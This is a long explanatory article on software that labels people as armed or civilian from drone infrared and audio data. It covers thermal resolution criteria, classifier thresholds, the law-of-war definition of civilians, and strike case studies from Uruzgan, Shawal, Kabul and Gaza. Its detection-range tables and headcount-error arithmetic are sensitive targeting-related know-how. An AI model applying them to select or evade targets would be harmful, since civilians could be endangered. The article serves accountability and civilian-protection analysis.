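# Automated classification of civilians from drone infrared and audio data, and why its criteria are hard to reconstruct

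## How heat and sound become a label

Automated classification of civilians from drone data uses software to sort the people a drone observes into categories such as "armed", "combatant" or "civilian". The drone usually carries a thermal infrared camera, which registers the heat that people and objects give off, and sometimes a microphone. A program searches the picture for human shapes, or the recording for telling sounds, and labels each one with a category. It passes the result to someone who decides whether to keep watching, send a patrol, approve a strike or call one off. The output can be as short as "five people, two armed, three civilians".

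Armed forces have a reason to want a system that labels people as civilians, since the law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians. But no armed force has publicly documented a system in service that does this from heat and sound together. Public knowledge comes instead from strikes in which people read infrared video by eye, research drones that find people, laboratory tests, and the legal rules a label would have to satisfy. Most of these involve the same steps, which are easiest to understand by following one person through them. Suppose a man is walking across a field at night, five kilometres from the drone, with something long in his hand.

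### From body heat to pixels

A person's skin and clothes emit infrared radiation, as does everything warmer than absolute zero. How much they emit depends on their temperature and their emissivity, which is how well a surface radiates compared with an ideal emitter. Gade and Moeslund (2014), in *Thermal Cameras and Applications*, put the emissivity of human skin very close to 1 and that of polished silver at 0.02. Air absorbs much of the infrared, so thermal cameras use two bands that pass through it, roughly 3 to 5 and 8 to 14 micrometres. A lens focuses the radiation on a grid of detectors, and each detector's reading sets the shade of grey of one pixel. Gade and Moeslund give a sensitivity of 0.04 degrees for ordinary models and 0.02 for cooled ones, so a warm person or a goat stands out clearly against cool grass.

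The camera records contrast in heat. Its image is monochrome and carries no direct information about wavelength, according to Harvard's *LWIR Camera*, a guide to a lecture demonstration. Any colours in a thermal picture are added by software to help the viewer. A flag on a sleeve is normally the same temperature as the sleeve, so it doesn't show up. A face has a visible pattern of warmer and cooler patches up close, but at a distance the whole head takes up only about a pixel.

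Heat cameras also do not show people through walls. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1992 scan of a home in Oregon by federal agents who suspected that its occupant was growing marijuana under hot lamps. The image showed that the garage roof and a side wall were warmer than the rest of the home, and the agents correctly inferred the lamps from that warmth. It showed no people, and the trial court found that the device "cannot penetrate walls or windows" to reveal what anyone inside was doing. The imager was crude even for its time, but the Court added that the most sophisticated models still measured heat from the outside of the wall. Window glass also lets very little thermal radiation through, which is why camera makers use germanium for the lenses. Some materials do let it through, such as the green rubbish bag under which a volunteer stays visible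 in the Harvard demonstration. A count of the people inside a building therefore has to come from footage of them entering or leaving, or from another source.

Software classifies sound in a similar way. A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a series of numbers. The software divides the series into short slices, measures how much energy each slice holds at each pitch, and compares the pattern with those of known sounds such as speech, engines or gunshots. With several microphones, it can also work out the direction of a sound. A recording of a gunshot does not show who fired or why, and noise from the drone's rotors can obscure other sounds.

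### How much detail a label needs

Military engineers divide seeing into levels. Detection means being able to tell that something is there. Recognition means being able to tell what class it belongs to, for example that it is a person. Identification means being able to tell what kind of person it is, or which individual.

John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, attached numbers to these levels in 1958. He had observers look through image intensifiers at bar charts and scale models of military vehicles, and worked out how fine a bar pattern the equipment had to resolve for them to detect, recognize or identify a vehicle half of the time. He measured this in line pairs, or cycles. A line pair is one dark bar and one light bar side by side, and the pairs are counted across the target, usually across its smaller dimension. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema,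 Smith and Birch, 2015) gives his averages as 1.0 ± 0.25 line pairs for detection, 4.0 ± 0.8 for recognition and 6.4 ± 1.5 for identification.

Suppose, for illustration, that the man in the field is 5 kilometres from a camera whose pixels each cover an angle of 50 microradians (millionths of a radian). That is finer than the 67 microradians per pixel of a sample camera in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army technical report (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004). At that distance, each pixel covers 0.00005 × 5,000 metres, or 25 centimetres. The man is about half a metre wide and 1.75 metres tall, so he fills 2 by 7 pixels if the camera sees him from the side, and fewer if it looks down steeply. A rifle barrel is around 2 centimetres thick, less than a tenth of a pixel.

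A line pair needs at least two pixels, so the man's width amounts to one line pair. That puts him right at Johnson's 50% mark for detection and a quarter of the way to recognition. A formula that Lawson and Johnson introduced in 1974, in the later form that Sjaardema and colleagues print, turns the shortfall into a probability:

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where r = N / N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r

N is the number of line pairs across the target, and N50 is the number at which half the attempts succeed. For recognition, the ratio r = N/N50 is 0.25, so the probability of success, P, is about 2%. For identification, P is about half a percent.

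Those percentages are rough, because they depend heavily on which thresholds are used. The US Army's ACQUIRE model of 1990 measured targets in two dimensions, in practice by the square root of the visible area, and lowered the thresholds to 0.75 line pairs for detection and 3 for recognition. With those values, the same formula gives a 98% chance of detection and about a 19% chance of recognition for the same 14 pixels. Both sets of thresholds are based mostly on vehicles, and both describe the average of a group of observers.

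Results vary widely around that average. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which detection required 0.5 line pairs in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one, and another in which the share of aircraft that observers identified correctly varied by as much as 60% with the viewing angle. A 1995 study also found differences between observers, with soldiers tending to react to a stimulus and civilians waiting until they were certain. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call the predictions of Johnson's method fundamentally flawed because it uses only the finest pattern an observer can make out and leaves out how clearly the observer sees coarser ones. They also warn that the low requirement for detection comes with many false alarms. The rough arithmetic is still good enough for the present purpose. Software can recover a little detail by combining successive frames, but it can't increase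 detail tenfold.

Infrared helps more with detecting objects than with telling them apart. In a 1998 compilation cited by Sjaardema and colleagues, detection required an average of 1.8 line pairs across 24 infrared tests and 4.6 across eight visible-light tests, although conditions varied widely. In a 2003 study, telling tanks apart required 11.5 line pairs in infrared but only 7.5 in visible light. The experimenter suspected that this was because infrared images lack details such as paint colour.

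Fourteen warm pixels in a single frame are weak evidence for the label "person". The classification has to depend on other evidence, such as the blob moving at walking pace, coming out of a house, or standing upright for a while and then sitting down.

The label "armed" is harder to assign. Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, observes that in conflicts without clear front lines there is no direct way to tell friend from foe, and that a carried weapon is at most a clue. He filmed a person holding 13 different objects in front of the chest, at four distances, and had 17 observers choose among the 13 with no time limit. From their answers he derived a provisional standard, measured across 24 centimetres: 2.5 line pairs to see that the person is carrying something, 3.5 to tell a weapon from civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object.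 In the illustrative picture, 24 centimetres is one pixel, or half a line pair. The table shows how close the same camera would have to come. It ignores blur, noise and weather, and it applies Johnson's vehicle figures to the human body, so the real distances would probably be shorter.

| Task, at a 50% chance for Johnson's figures | Line pairs needed | Measured across | Largest usable pixel | Distance for the illustrative camera |
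|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is there (Johnson) | 1.0 | 50 cm | 25 cm | 5,000 m |
| It is a person (Johnson) | 4.0 | 50 cm | 6.3 cm | 1,250 m |
| The person carries an object (Adomeit) | 2.5 | 24 cm | 4.8 cm | 960 m |
| It is a particular kind of person (Johnson) | 6.4 | 50 cm | 3.9 cm | 780 m |
| The object is a weapon or civilian equipment (Adomeit) | 3.5 | 24 cm | 3.4 cm | 690 m |
| The object is, say, an AK-47 or a shovel (Adomeit) | 5.0 | 24 cm | 2.4 cm | 480 m |

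An operator can zoom in instead of flying closer, but the camera then covers less ground. A camera of 640 by 480 pixels covers 160 by 120 metres at 25 centimetres per pixel, and about 15 by 12 metres at 2.4 centimetres per pixel. When the operator has zoomed in far enough to identify an object in a man's hand, the rest of the field is out of view.

Even in a sharp image, how reliably an object can be identified depends on what else it might be. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs write that a discrimination is "always a comparison", so asking at what range a sensor can identify a Russian T72 tank is only half a question. In the 1991 Iraq war, the answer depended on whether an ally fielded American M60 tanks, which look different from a T72, or Russian T62s, which look much the same. The same problem arises with handheld objects. Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005), in *Handheld threat object identification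 performance of 2D visible imagery*, used a test set of twelve weapons and likely lookalikes, including a hand grenade and a mobile phone. Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, also used twelve objects, from harmless to potentially lethal, and imaged each from twelve angles in visible light and both thermal bands. A success rate from such tests applies only to the objects tested, so it does not carry over to a farming district at harvest time, where the objects likely to be mistaken for weapons are hoes, pipes and irrigation tools.

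### What the classifier adds

An automated system sorts its inputs with a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories and is usually trained on labelled examples. Hinzmann, Stegemann and colleagues (2020) describe one in unusual detail in *Deep Learning-based Human Detection for UAVs with Optical and Infrared Cameras*. They built it at ETH Zurich to find victims in search and rescue, not for targeting, but the steps are general.

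A neural network (a program made of many layers of simple calculations) draws boxes around likely humans in each frame and gives each box a score. A tracker links a person's boxes across frames under one ID number, forming a track. The software uses two views from different positions to locate the person on a map, and discards any box whose real area in square metres is too large for a human. When the drone flies over the same ground again, the software uses location and appearance to decide whether it has already recorded a person. A mistake here can count one person twice or merge two people into one, which makes the headcount wrong. Hinzmann and colleagues did this matching with the ordinary colour camera, which gives the software much more to compare than a heat image does.

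The network learns to recognize humans from many thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around them, without anyone writing down what a human looks like. During training, the network scores each candidate region, a formula called the loss measures how far off the score was, and the training procedure adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce the loss. In its basic form, the loss is −log p, where p is the score the network gave to the correct answer. It is close to zero when p is close to 1, and large when p is close to 0. The Zurich system multiplies this by (1 − p)^γ. If γ is 2, an example that already scores 0.9 keeps only a hundredth of its weight. Aerial images contain a lot of empty ground, and without a correction like this, training would concentrate on that ground and neglect the few pixels that show people.

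The network's categories come from the labels people give its training images. In the team's own thermal images, annotators drew 37,228 boxes around humans and recorded each individual's ID, their pose (upright, sitting or lying) and whether something hid them from view. They did not record "armed" or "civilian", so the network cannot produce either label. To add "armed", annotators would need footage in which they knew who held a weapon, and for "civilian" they would need to know the legal status of everyone in the picture on the day of filming.

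A score is a number, typically between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the input resembles a category's training examples by the network's internal measure. A score of 0.8 reliably means "right eight times out of ten" only if somebody has checked the scores against known outcomes, under conditions like those of the flight. A network trained on cool Alpine meadows may return 0.8 just as often over a desert at noon, where the ground is as warm as a body.

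The software displays a label when a score exceeds a set threshold. As another illustration, five people might score 0.91, 0.64, 0.48, 0.35 and 0.12 for "armed". The screen would show "two armed" with a threshold of 0.6, "three armed" with 0.4 and "one armed" with 0.7. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (unarmed people labelled "armed"), and raising it produces more false negatives (armed people without the label). Somebody judged which error would have worse consequences, perhaps years earlier and for another mission, and the screen does not display that judgement. If the software reports everyone below the threshold as a civilian, "three civilians" at a threshold of 0.6 means only "three people who scored under 0.6 for armed". The measured error rates of actual thermal detectors vary a lot from one test to the next.

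### From "armed" to "civilian"

In the law of war, a civilian is a person who does not belong to the armed forces or to an organised armed group. In a war between states, combatants are members of the armed forces other than medical and religious staff. They may take part in the fighting, and the enemy may attack them. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by planting a mine or firing at troops. The law also protects soldiers from attack if they have surrendered or are disabled by wounds or illness.

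Whether a person is a civilian or is protected from attack does not depend on how they look. An army cook is a combatant even when unarmed, and a shepherd who carries a rifle to guard against thieves is still a civilian. A wounded soldier on the ground has protection he did not have a minute earlier, though the camera would have shown much the same warm shape both times.

Each step therefore depends on information the sensor did not record. Labeling a warm blob a "person" requires knowing how people move and what else in the area is warm. Labeling that person "armed" requires knowing what people there commonly carry. Labeling them "civilian" requires knowing whom they work for, what they have been doing, and what they are about to do. A camera that follows them for hours may record some of their conduct, but it will not record whom they work for.

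*Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment about a fictional unarmed surveillance drone on a United Nations mission. The drone is used with a decision support system, which is software that presents information or recommendations to a person who decides. The operator sorts the people on the screen into categories such as "enemy troops, no-threat" and "non-combatants, important". The system combines the drone's sensor data, information from outside databases, and the operator's own perception and judgement. Even on paper, the designers could not get to "non-combatant" from the sensor alone, and a database brings in criteria that somebody else set.

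Soldiers traditionally wore uniforms and insignia, which made their legal status visible at a glance. In *Targeting in International Law*, Parsa calls the uniform the law's original "technology of visualisation". Insurgents who fight in civilian clothes remove this visible sign, and the US military has responded with pattern-of-life analysis, which infers a person's connections from his movements, visits and contacts. A shepherd is a civilian whether or not anybody can see it, and without a definition independent of what the sensor shows, it would make no sense to call a label wrong. Parsa therefore goes too far in concluding that ways of seeing and political intentions, rather than legal definitions, produced the categories of civilian and combatant. But Parsa is persuasive on the narrower point that the law assumed a visible sign and that heat cameras came into use in wars where it was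 often missing. Even where soldiers wore uniforms and insignia, these cameras would not have shown most of what identified them.

### Why the criteria are hard to recover

The criteria behind a label are the features, training labels, thresholds and rules that determine which label a person receives. Opacity means that an operator using the label during an operation, or a reviewer examining it afterwards, cannot establish what those criteria were. It has several causes, which need different remedies.

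The network itself is one reason the criteria are hard to reconstruct. Older programs for finding people relied on features that engineers had designed, such as counts of edge directions in a patch of the image, and a reviewer could look these up. A deep network forms its features during training and spreads them over millions of numbers, so even its developers cannot find a written rule in it such as "long object near the hand". Choices made before training are just as hard to see in the finished network. When Hinzmann and colleagues used the standard settings for box sizes, only 33.2% of the thermal examples contributed to the final stage of training, because the people in the rest were too small to match any of the preset boxes. New settings raised the share to 88.1%. If the team had not noticed the problem and published it, nothing on an operator's screen would have shown that the detector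 had learned from only about a third of its thermal examples.

Secrecy is a more ordinary reason the criteria are hard to reconstruct. Armed forces have reason to classify training data and thresholds, since an opponent who knew them could learn to stay below the cut-off. Secrecy has hampered research even on Johnson's criteria, which amount to a short table of numbers. Sjaardema and colleagues had trouble obtaining some reports they needed because these were or had been classified, and they note that British Aerospace never published its ORACLE model of human vision in full.

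To reconstruct a label, a reviewer needs the original frames, the model version, the threshold in force at the time, the scores, and whatever databases or messages the operator had open. Systems may store none of this by default. In a milder precedent from night-vision research, many early experiments did not report how faithfully their equipment reproduced fine detail, so much of their data is of no use today. Even if a court or parliament orders an army to open a secret file, it cannot recover a threshold that nobody logged or make a network's features interpretable.

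The category "civilian" may have no fixed counterpart in the sensor data, a further problem that would remain even if the network were readable, the files open and the logs complete. "Person" roughly has one, a warm upright shape of a certain size that moves in a certain way. But a man digging by a road at night produces the same pixels whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a drain. He is taking a direct part in hostilities only if he is burying a bomb, and even then, if he belongs to no armed group, he regains his protection once the digging and any acts that form part of it are over. A classifier trained on such scenes would learn whatever correlated with the annotators' verdicts, such as the hour, the road or the number of companions. A reviewer who extracted those criteria would find a list of circumstances, none of which appears in the legal definition.

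## Infrared video read by people: Uruzgan 2010, Shawal 2015 and Kabul 2021

Drone crews and video analysts already do by eye what an automated classifier would do, and three US strikes that killed civilians provide a record of how they do it. Software that takes over some of this work needs only to make fewer or less serious mistakes than people make with the same pictures. The strikes don't show how often people are wrong, because these cases became known through their mistakes. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), which studies four American and Israeli operations of this kind, points out that such a sample leaves out the decisions that went well. But the records do show where a label came from, who changed it, and what information never reached the person who decided.

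### Uruzgan: from "child" to "military-age male"

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, to search for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village, and a Predator drone began to follow them. More than three and a half hours later, two American helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The passengers were Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety.

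The Predator's crew sat at an air base in Nevada and consisted of a pilot, a sensor operator who aimed the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator who read out incoming text messages. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same pictures and typed what they saw into a chat window. The pilot spoke by radio to an air controller in Khod, who worked beside the ground commander. The commander decided whether to strike. The screeners had no direct line to the air controller, so he learned what they saw only if the crew passed it on.

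These details are public because Cloud, Moore and Welsh published the official transcript in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), after their newspaper obtained it through a freedom of information request. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) calls the surrounding documents the only public record of an armed drone's crew at work during a live operation. The geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction, *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), sets the crew's talk beside the chat messages and interviews in the US Army's investigation.

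The air controller labeled the vehicles hostile before there was evidence that they were. When the gunship reported them, he replied that they were "bad" and that his side would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The rules of engagement required positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a target was a legitimate military one. Holder shows that the crew mostly used "positive identification" for spotting weapons and, less often, for spotting military-age males, meaning men or boys whom the viewer judges old enough to fight. The phrase "military-age male" did not appear in the rules, and it describes apparent age and sex, neither of which makes anyone a combatant. The air controller later told investigators that it could cover a boy of 13.

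Weapons were hard to see from about 14,000 feet (4.3 kilometres). In an exchange printed in CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, the pilot wondered whether a man had left a rifle behind. The sensor operator thought it might be a warm spot where the man had been sitting. He added that he had only ever made out rifles when people moved them, fired them or slung them across their shoulders. At about 5:30 he noticed a cold spot on several passengers' chests. A loose fold of clothing could produce one on a February night, but the pilot concluded that the men were wrapping weapons in their clothes to hide them from the camera. By the end, the crew and the screeners had agreed that there were three rifles, but there were no weapons in the vehicles.

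The screeners reported at least one child at 5:36 and two children at 5:38. The sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but slow to call a rifle, and asked why they hadn't written "possible child". He then told the air controller about two "possible children". He later told investigators that the crew added "possible" to any screener call they were unsure of. The table follows this label and several others along the chain.

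| Local time | Original observation or request | What someone else passed on or recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34–5:36 | Screeners: one possible weapon | Headquarters log in Kandahar: 43–55 people "in two groups carrying weapons", positively identified |
| 5:38 | Screeners: two children | Pilot to air controller: two possible children |
| 5:40–5:41 | Screeners: a man helps a child into a vehicle. Crew: two men seem to wrestle in another | Pilot to air controller: "potential use of human shields" |
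| 5:41–6:30 | Ground commander: request for aircraft as a precaution | Helicopter crew: two or three trucks with heavy weapons, 35–50 Taliban closing in |
| 7:10 | Screeners: vehicles leaving the area, too far from the troops to be flanking them | Nothing |
| 7:38–7:40 | Screeners, as relayed: 21 military-age males, no women, two possible children | Crew to air controller: early teens, then only one adolescent |

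The Kandahar log may have drawn on the gunship's reports as well as the Predator's, but the gunship's crew could not confirm any weapons either. The officer who kept the log had held the post for three weeks. All three of the more senior officers at that headquarters were asleep, and he made no further entry for two hours.

The screeners made some of the changes themselves. When the air controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, the sensor operator suggested an age of about 12 without consulting the screeners. They then agreed on "adolescents" and reduced the number to one. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The screeners were more careful than the crew, but they still counted no women. One of the women later recalled that men and women had got out together for the dawn prayer, which took place in view of the camera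 at 6:17. As the sun came up, the sensor operator switched from infrared to colour, which gave a better picture, but nobody reported a woman until after the strike.

By then almost nothing the passengers did could persuade the crew that they were civilians. An observation supports the label "fighter" only to the extent that fighters are more likely than civilians to produce it. Devout Muslims of every kind pray at dawn, but the crew took the passengers' prayer as a sign that they were Taliban. Driving towards Khod looked like an attack, and turning west when two jets flew overhead looked like an attempt to attack from the side. The screeners twice wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving, but the crew never passed this on. When an investigator later asked the air controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, he answered, "Travelled north."

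The helicopters struck at about 8:45, when the vehicles were 21 kilometres from Khod. Within six minutes someone reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes, children. According to Holder, village elders named 23 dead, while US military investigations identified 15 or 16. The official release, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gave "up to 23" killed and 12 injured.

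Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for not giving the ground commander the evidence against his view. The US commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. General Robert Otto reached a similar conclusion about the children in a separate Air Force investigation, writing that the crew's communications allowed them "to be transformed into military aged males" (Type Investigations, 2013).

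Holder attributes the errors largely to the crew's task, which was to find what the rules required for a strike. The crew therefore looked for weapons, adult males and tactical movement, and never asked whether the passengers might not be fighters. Holder does not claim that the crew knew the passengers were civilians, and accepts that one case can't show how other crews behave. The pilot gave investigators a different reason, saying that treating the convoy as a flanking force was "the most conservative call" because it kept the troops on the ground safe. One investigator, a former brigade commander, understood a conservative call to mean not firing.

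The pilot may well have been sincere. He applied a low threshold for "hostile" because he thought missing an attack would be worse than misjudging a civilian vehicle, and classification software can be given a low threshold for exactly the same reason. Nobody had written his threshold down, and investigators learned of it only by interviewing him. But they were able to reconstruct much of how the label arose from the transcript, the chat log and 57 interviews.

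### Shawal: four people counted, six bodies

The mistake in Uruzgan was mainly one of classification, but five years later the CIA miscounted the people in a compound in Pakistan's Shawal Valley. Its drones fired on the compound on 15 January 2015. The CIA did not know who the men inside were. US officials described the attack as a signature strike, meaning that the agency chose the target from patterns of behaviour. According to *First Evidence of a Blunder* (2015), a New York Times report published by NDTV, drones had watched four men come and go for weeks while analysts listened to phone calls.

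Policy at the time required "near certainty" that no civilians would die. CorpWatch says there were more than 400 hours of video and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the CIA also used the drone's heat sensors to make sure nobody else was hiding in the compound. Press Herald reported that the analysts were certain the compound had exactly four occupants. The drones kept filming after the strike, and the analysts saw six bodies removed from the rubble.

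Two of the dead were aid workers whom al-Qaeda had taken hostage: Warren Weinstein, a 73-year-old American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, a 37-year-old Italian. The total number of dead is uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim's family* counts five, the two hostages and three al-Qaeda members, while Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, gives a range of five to seven.

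Reports after the strike suggested that al-Qaeda had held the hostages underground. An Italian autopsy provides some physical evidence for this. It found no blast wounds on Lo Porto, which suggested to the family's lawyer, Andrea Saccucci, that he had suffocated. A cellar would explain suffocation, but so might a closed room that collapsed or filled with smoke, since the missiles set the house on fire. Saccucci found it hard to believe that the captors had kept both men underground 24 hours a day for a month.

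The hostages may not have been there for a month, so the underground explanation is plausible but unproven. A US official told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the surveillance was "near-persistent" but not constant. Officials eventually concluded that either the hostages were inside before the surveillance began and never moved, or the captors brought them in during a gap.

As in *Kyllo*, an ordinary roof or wall would have been enough to hide a person, so the heat check could have failed even if no one was in a cellar. CorpWatch notes that these cameras can't see into basements but still finds the failure surprising, because a winter night in the countryside should have been ideal for them. But cold makes people easier to detect only when they are outdoors, and the check could reveal very little about anyone indoors.

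A short calculation shows how little. Let p be the probability, before the check, that an extra person is present, and d the probability that the check would reveal that person. Assume also that the check never shows someone who isn't there. If it shows nothing, the probability that someone is present becomes:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. If the extra person is standing in the open and d is 95%, an empty picture reduces the probability to about 0.6%. If the person is under a roof and d is 5%, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. The analyst sees the same empty picture in both cases, but it is strong evidence that no extra person is there only if the sensor would probably have shown one.

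More hours of video help only if each hour adds a new chance of seeing someone. If a hidden man had an independent 1% chance of appearing in any given hour, 400 hours of video would miss him less than 2% of the time. If his captors never let him out, 400 hours would be no better than one. This partly supports Saccucci's doubt, since a hostage who came up for air now and then should eventually have appeared. Analysts might also have seen a hostage and mistaken him for one of the four men they already knew about, especially in infrared, but this is only a possibility.

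The analysts saw four people coming and going, which meant that at least four were present, but they treated the count as exact. Information from outside the video might have made them more cautious. Airwars notes reports that the CIA had detected a Western hostage in Pakistan a year before the strike and had not kept that person under surveillance.

US officials told Lo Porto's family that independent analysts had examined the operation twice and found that the CIA had followed all the guidelines. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that demanding a higher standard of proof could end such operations. If both claims are right, the CIA could meet the "near certainty" standard with a check that could not have detected the people it was meant to protect.

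### Kabul, and what video does to judgement

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike near Kabul airport hit a white Toyota that the military believed was carrying a bomb for the Islamic State. It killed ten civilians, three men and seven children, according to a fact sheet from the Air Force Inspector General (2021). Krebs reports that military investigators blamed a misinterpretation of the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video. Reason's *Released Video Footage Shows Disastrous U.S. Drone Strike That Killed Kabul Family* describes footage from two drones showing children nearby moments before the explosion. The full investigation is classified, so outside reviewers cannot trace the label step by step, as they can for Uruzgan.

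Krebs argues that aerial video misleads partly because it is so useful. Viewers absorbed in the picture easily forget its technical limits, such as a narrow view and the loss of colour in infrared, and fill the gaps with what they expect. In an experiment by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods that Krebs summarises, participants managed a simulated emergency using live aerial images, written data and spoken messages. They trusted the images most, and nearly all missed important changes that appeared only in the other sources.

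One of Krebs's cases shows how weak the criteria for a label can be. On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators were watching what they believed was a closed Hamas compound at Gaza's harbour when several figures ran in. The operators labelled them Hamas operatives. Two missiles killed four children aged 10 and 11 and injured four more. An intelligence officer testified that children and men run differently and that he'd had "a feeling" these were adults. The only visible sign the state cited was that the figures moved "swiftly", which doesn't distinguish operatives from children running on a beach.

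Israel's state lawyers argued that the forces could not have identified the figures as children from the air. The attorney general's office accepted that they were easy to recognize as children in photographs taken from the ground. Krebs asks why, in that case, the military relied on the aerial view as its main precaution. This strong objection applies equally to software that uses the same pictures, because a classifier can't distinguish a man from a ten-year-old if the sensor hasn't captured the difference.

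Krebs also claims, less convincingly, that the drone's lens itself "constructed" the children as targets. In Uruzgan, the screeners and the crew watched the same video and disagreed about the children and the route. The camera limited what both groups could see, but their disagreement came from their expectations and their jobs. An FMV (full-motion video) analyst gave McHale the same explanation, complaining that the crew's desire to engage targets got in the way of its assessments.

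### How an unverified label becomes a record

The Intercept published leaked documents about an American campaign in northeastern Afghanistan in which drones and other aircraft killed 155 people over five months. Nineteen were the intended targets. After the strikes, the military classified the other 136 as "enemy killed in action".

A source in the US intelligence community told The Intercept, in a remark Holder quotes, that the military applied the label unless evidence proved that the dead person was not a military-age male, or was one but not an unlawful enemy combatant. DefenceTalk reported that The Intercept's unnamed leaker said anyone caught nearby was "guilty by association". The White House spokesman replied that counterterrorism operations "go to great lengths to limit civilian casualties".

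The numbers come from documents, but the description of the rule depends on anonymous testimony. Some of the 136 people may well have been fighters, but under the rule as described, the record can't show how many, because it has the same wording for people identified as enemies and people nobody knew anything about. Correcting such an entry takes evidence from outside the video. In Shawal, the CIA began to investigate the two unexplained bodies after it picked up talk about "Westerners" at the compound.

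The leaked documents are about counting the dead rather than training classifiers, so the consequences for software have to be inferred. If a developer trained a network on strike videos labelled with the category each dead person received in the files, it would learn to predict whom the military had recorded as an enemy, whether or not that person was one. Random labelling errors would partly cancel out over many examples, but if doubtful cases were always labelled the same way, the network would learn to label them that way too.

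Testing the network on other records from the same files would not expose the problem. If, for illustration, 40 of the 155 people had been civilians, a classifier that reproduced every entry would score 100% on the test but be wrong about 26% of the people. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping "unknown" as a separate category and storing the evidence behind each label, but that evidence would have to come from someone who did not make the original judgement. A training set built from the Uruzgan report of 7:38 would have contained 21 military-age males and no women.

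### The case for automation

These failures also provide an argument for software. A program doesn't get angry when someone reports a child, and it can keep checking the edge of the picture while everyone else stares at the target. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, wrote for CNA, an American research organisation whose earlier work covered several thousand incidents of civilian harm. They propose starting with four functions:

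- An alert for transient civilians would use object detection to watch the area around a target and warn the operators when additional people appear.
- A comparison of old and new images would flag changes since the military estimated the likely harm to civilians, such as an extra vehicle beside a building.
- A tracking check would warn that the vehicle on the screen may no longer be the one the crew was following, for example after a civilian car and a suspect's car have crossed paths.
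- A symbol detector would look for protective signs such as the red cross and red crescent.

These tools direct attention to things that people may have missed, and none of them has to determine whether a person is a civilian in the legal sense. A false alarm will often lead to nothing more than a second look. They are therefore much more realistic than a program that labels everyone on the screen. They would still depend on the sensor. A red cross is hard to find in an image without colour, and an alert for additional people would not have gone off over Shawal if the hostages never came outside.

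Lewis and Ilachinski test their ideas against one strike, in Kabul, and conclude that such tools might have helped avert the harm. This seems reasonable, since children were visible in the footage. They also write that no tool will remove the risk, that much more work is needed, and that they do not see armed forces trying to field equipment because it protects civilians. Australia's forces, however, had at least tried symbol recognition in field experiments.

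Uruzgan is a harder test for the proposal. At 5:36 the screeners had just told the crew that there was a child near one of the vehicles, so an automatic alert to the crew would only have repeated this. To make a difference, the alert would have had to reach the ground commander directly, without the pilot adding the word "possible".

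## Thermal detectors that find people, count them and look for weapons

Lewis and Ilachinski propose, among other tools, an alert for when people enter a target area. It depends on software that can find and count people in a heat image. Researchers have measured how well such software works, though *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that many of the public datasets they use come from search and rescue. They have done much less to measure how well software detects weapons.

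### From one frame to a headcount

The detector receives a thermal frame as a grid of grey values, for example 640 pixels wide and 512 high. YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used family of neural networks, processes the whole grid in one pass and outputs a candidate box and a score for "person" at several thousand positions. The software then discards every box that scores below a set threshold, which removes nearly all of them.

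The detector usually responds to the same person at several neighbouring positions, so the software then removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 for boxes that don't touch to 1 for identical boxes. The number of boxes left at the end is the headcount for that frame, and the number of separate tracks across all frames gives a headcount for the flight.

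Removing duplicate boxes can make the headcount too low or too high. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) tested detectors on HIT-UAV, a public set of 2,898 thermal images taken by drones from heights of 60 to 130 metres. The median person in it fills a box of 12 by 19 pixels, and the smallest people fill about 4 by 12. Suppose the software deletes any box whose IoU with a better one (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is above 0.5. If two people of median size stand almost in line with the camera, so that one box is three pixels to the side of the other, the IoU is (12 − 3)/(12 + 3), or 0.6, and the software counts one person instead of two.

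The same rule can produce the opposite error with the smallest people. Two boxes on one person that are offset by two pixels horizontally and one vertically have an IoU of 0.30, so the rule keeps both and the person is counted twice. A lower IoU limit would remove this double count but also merge more neighbouring people.

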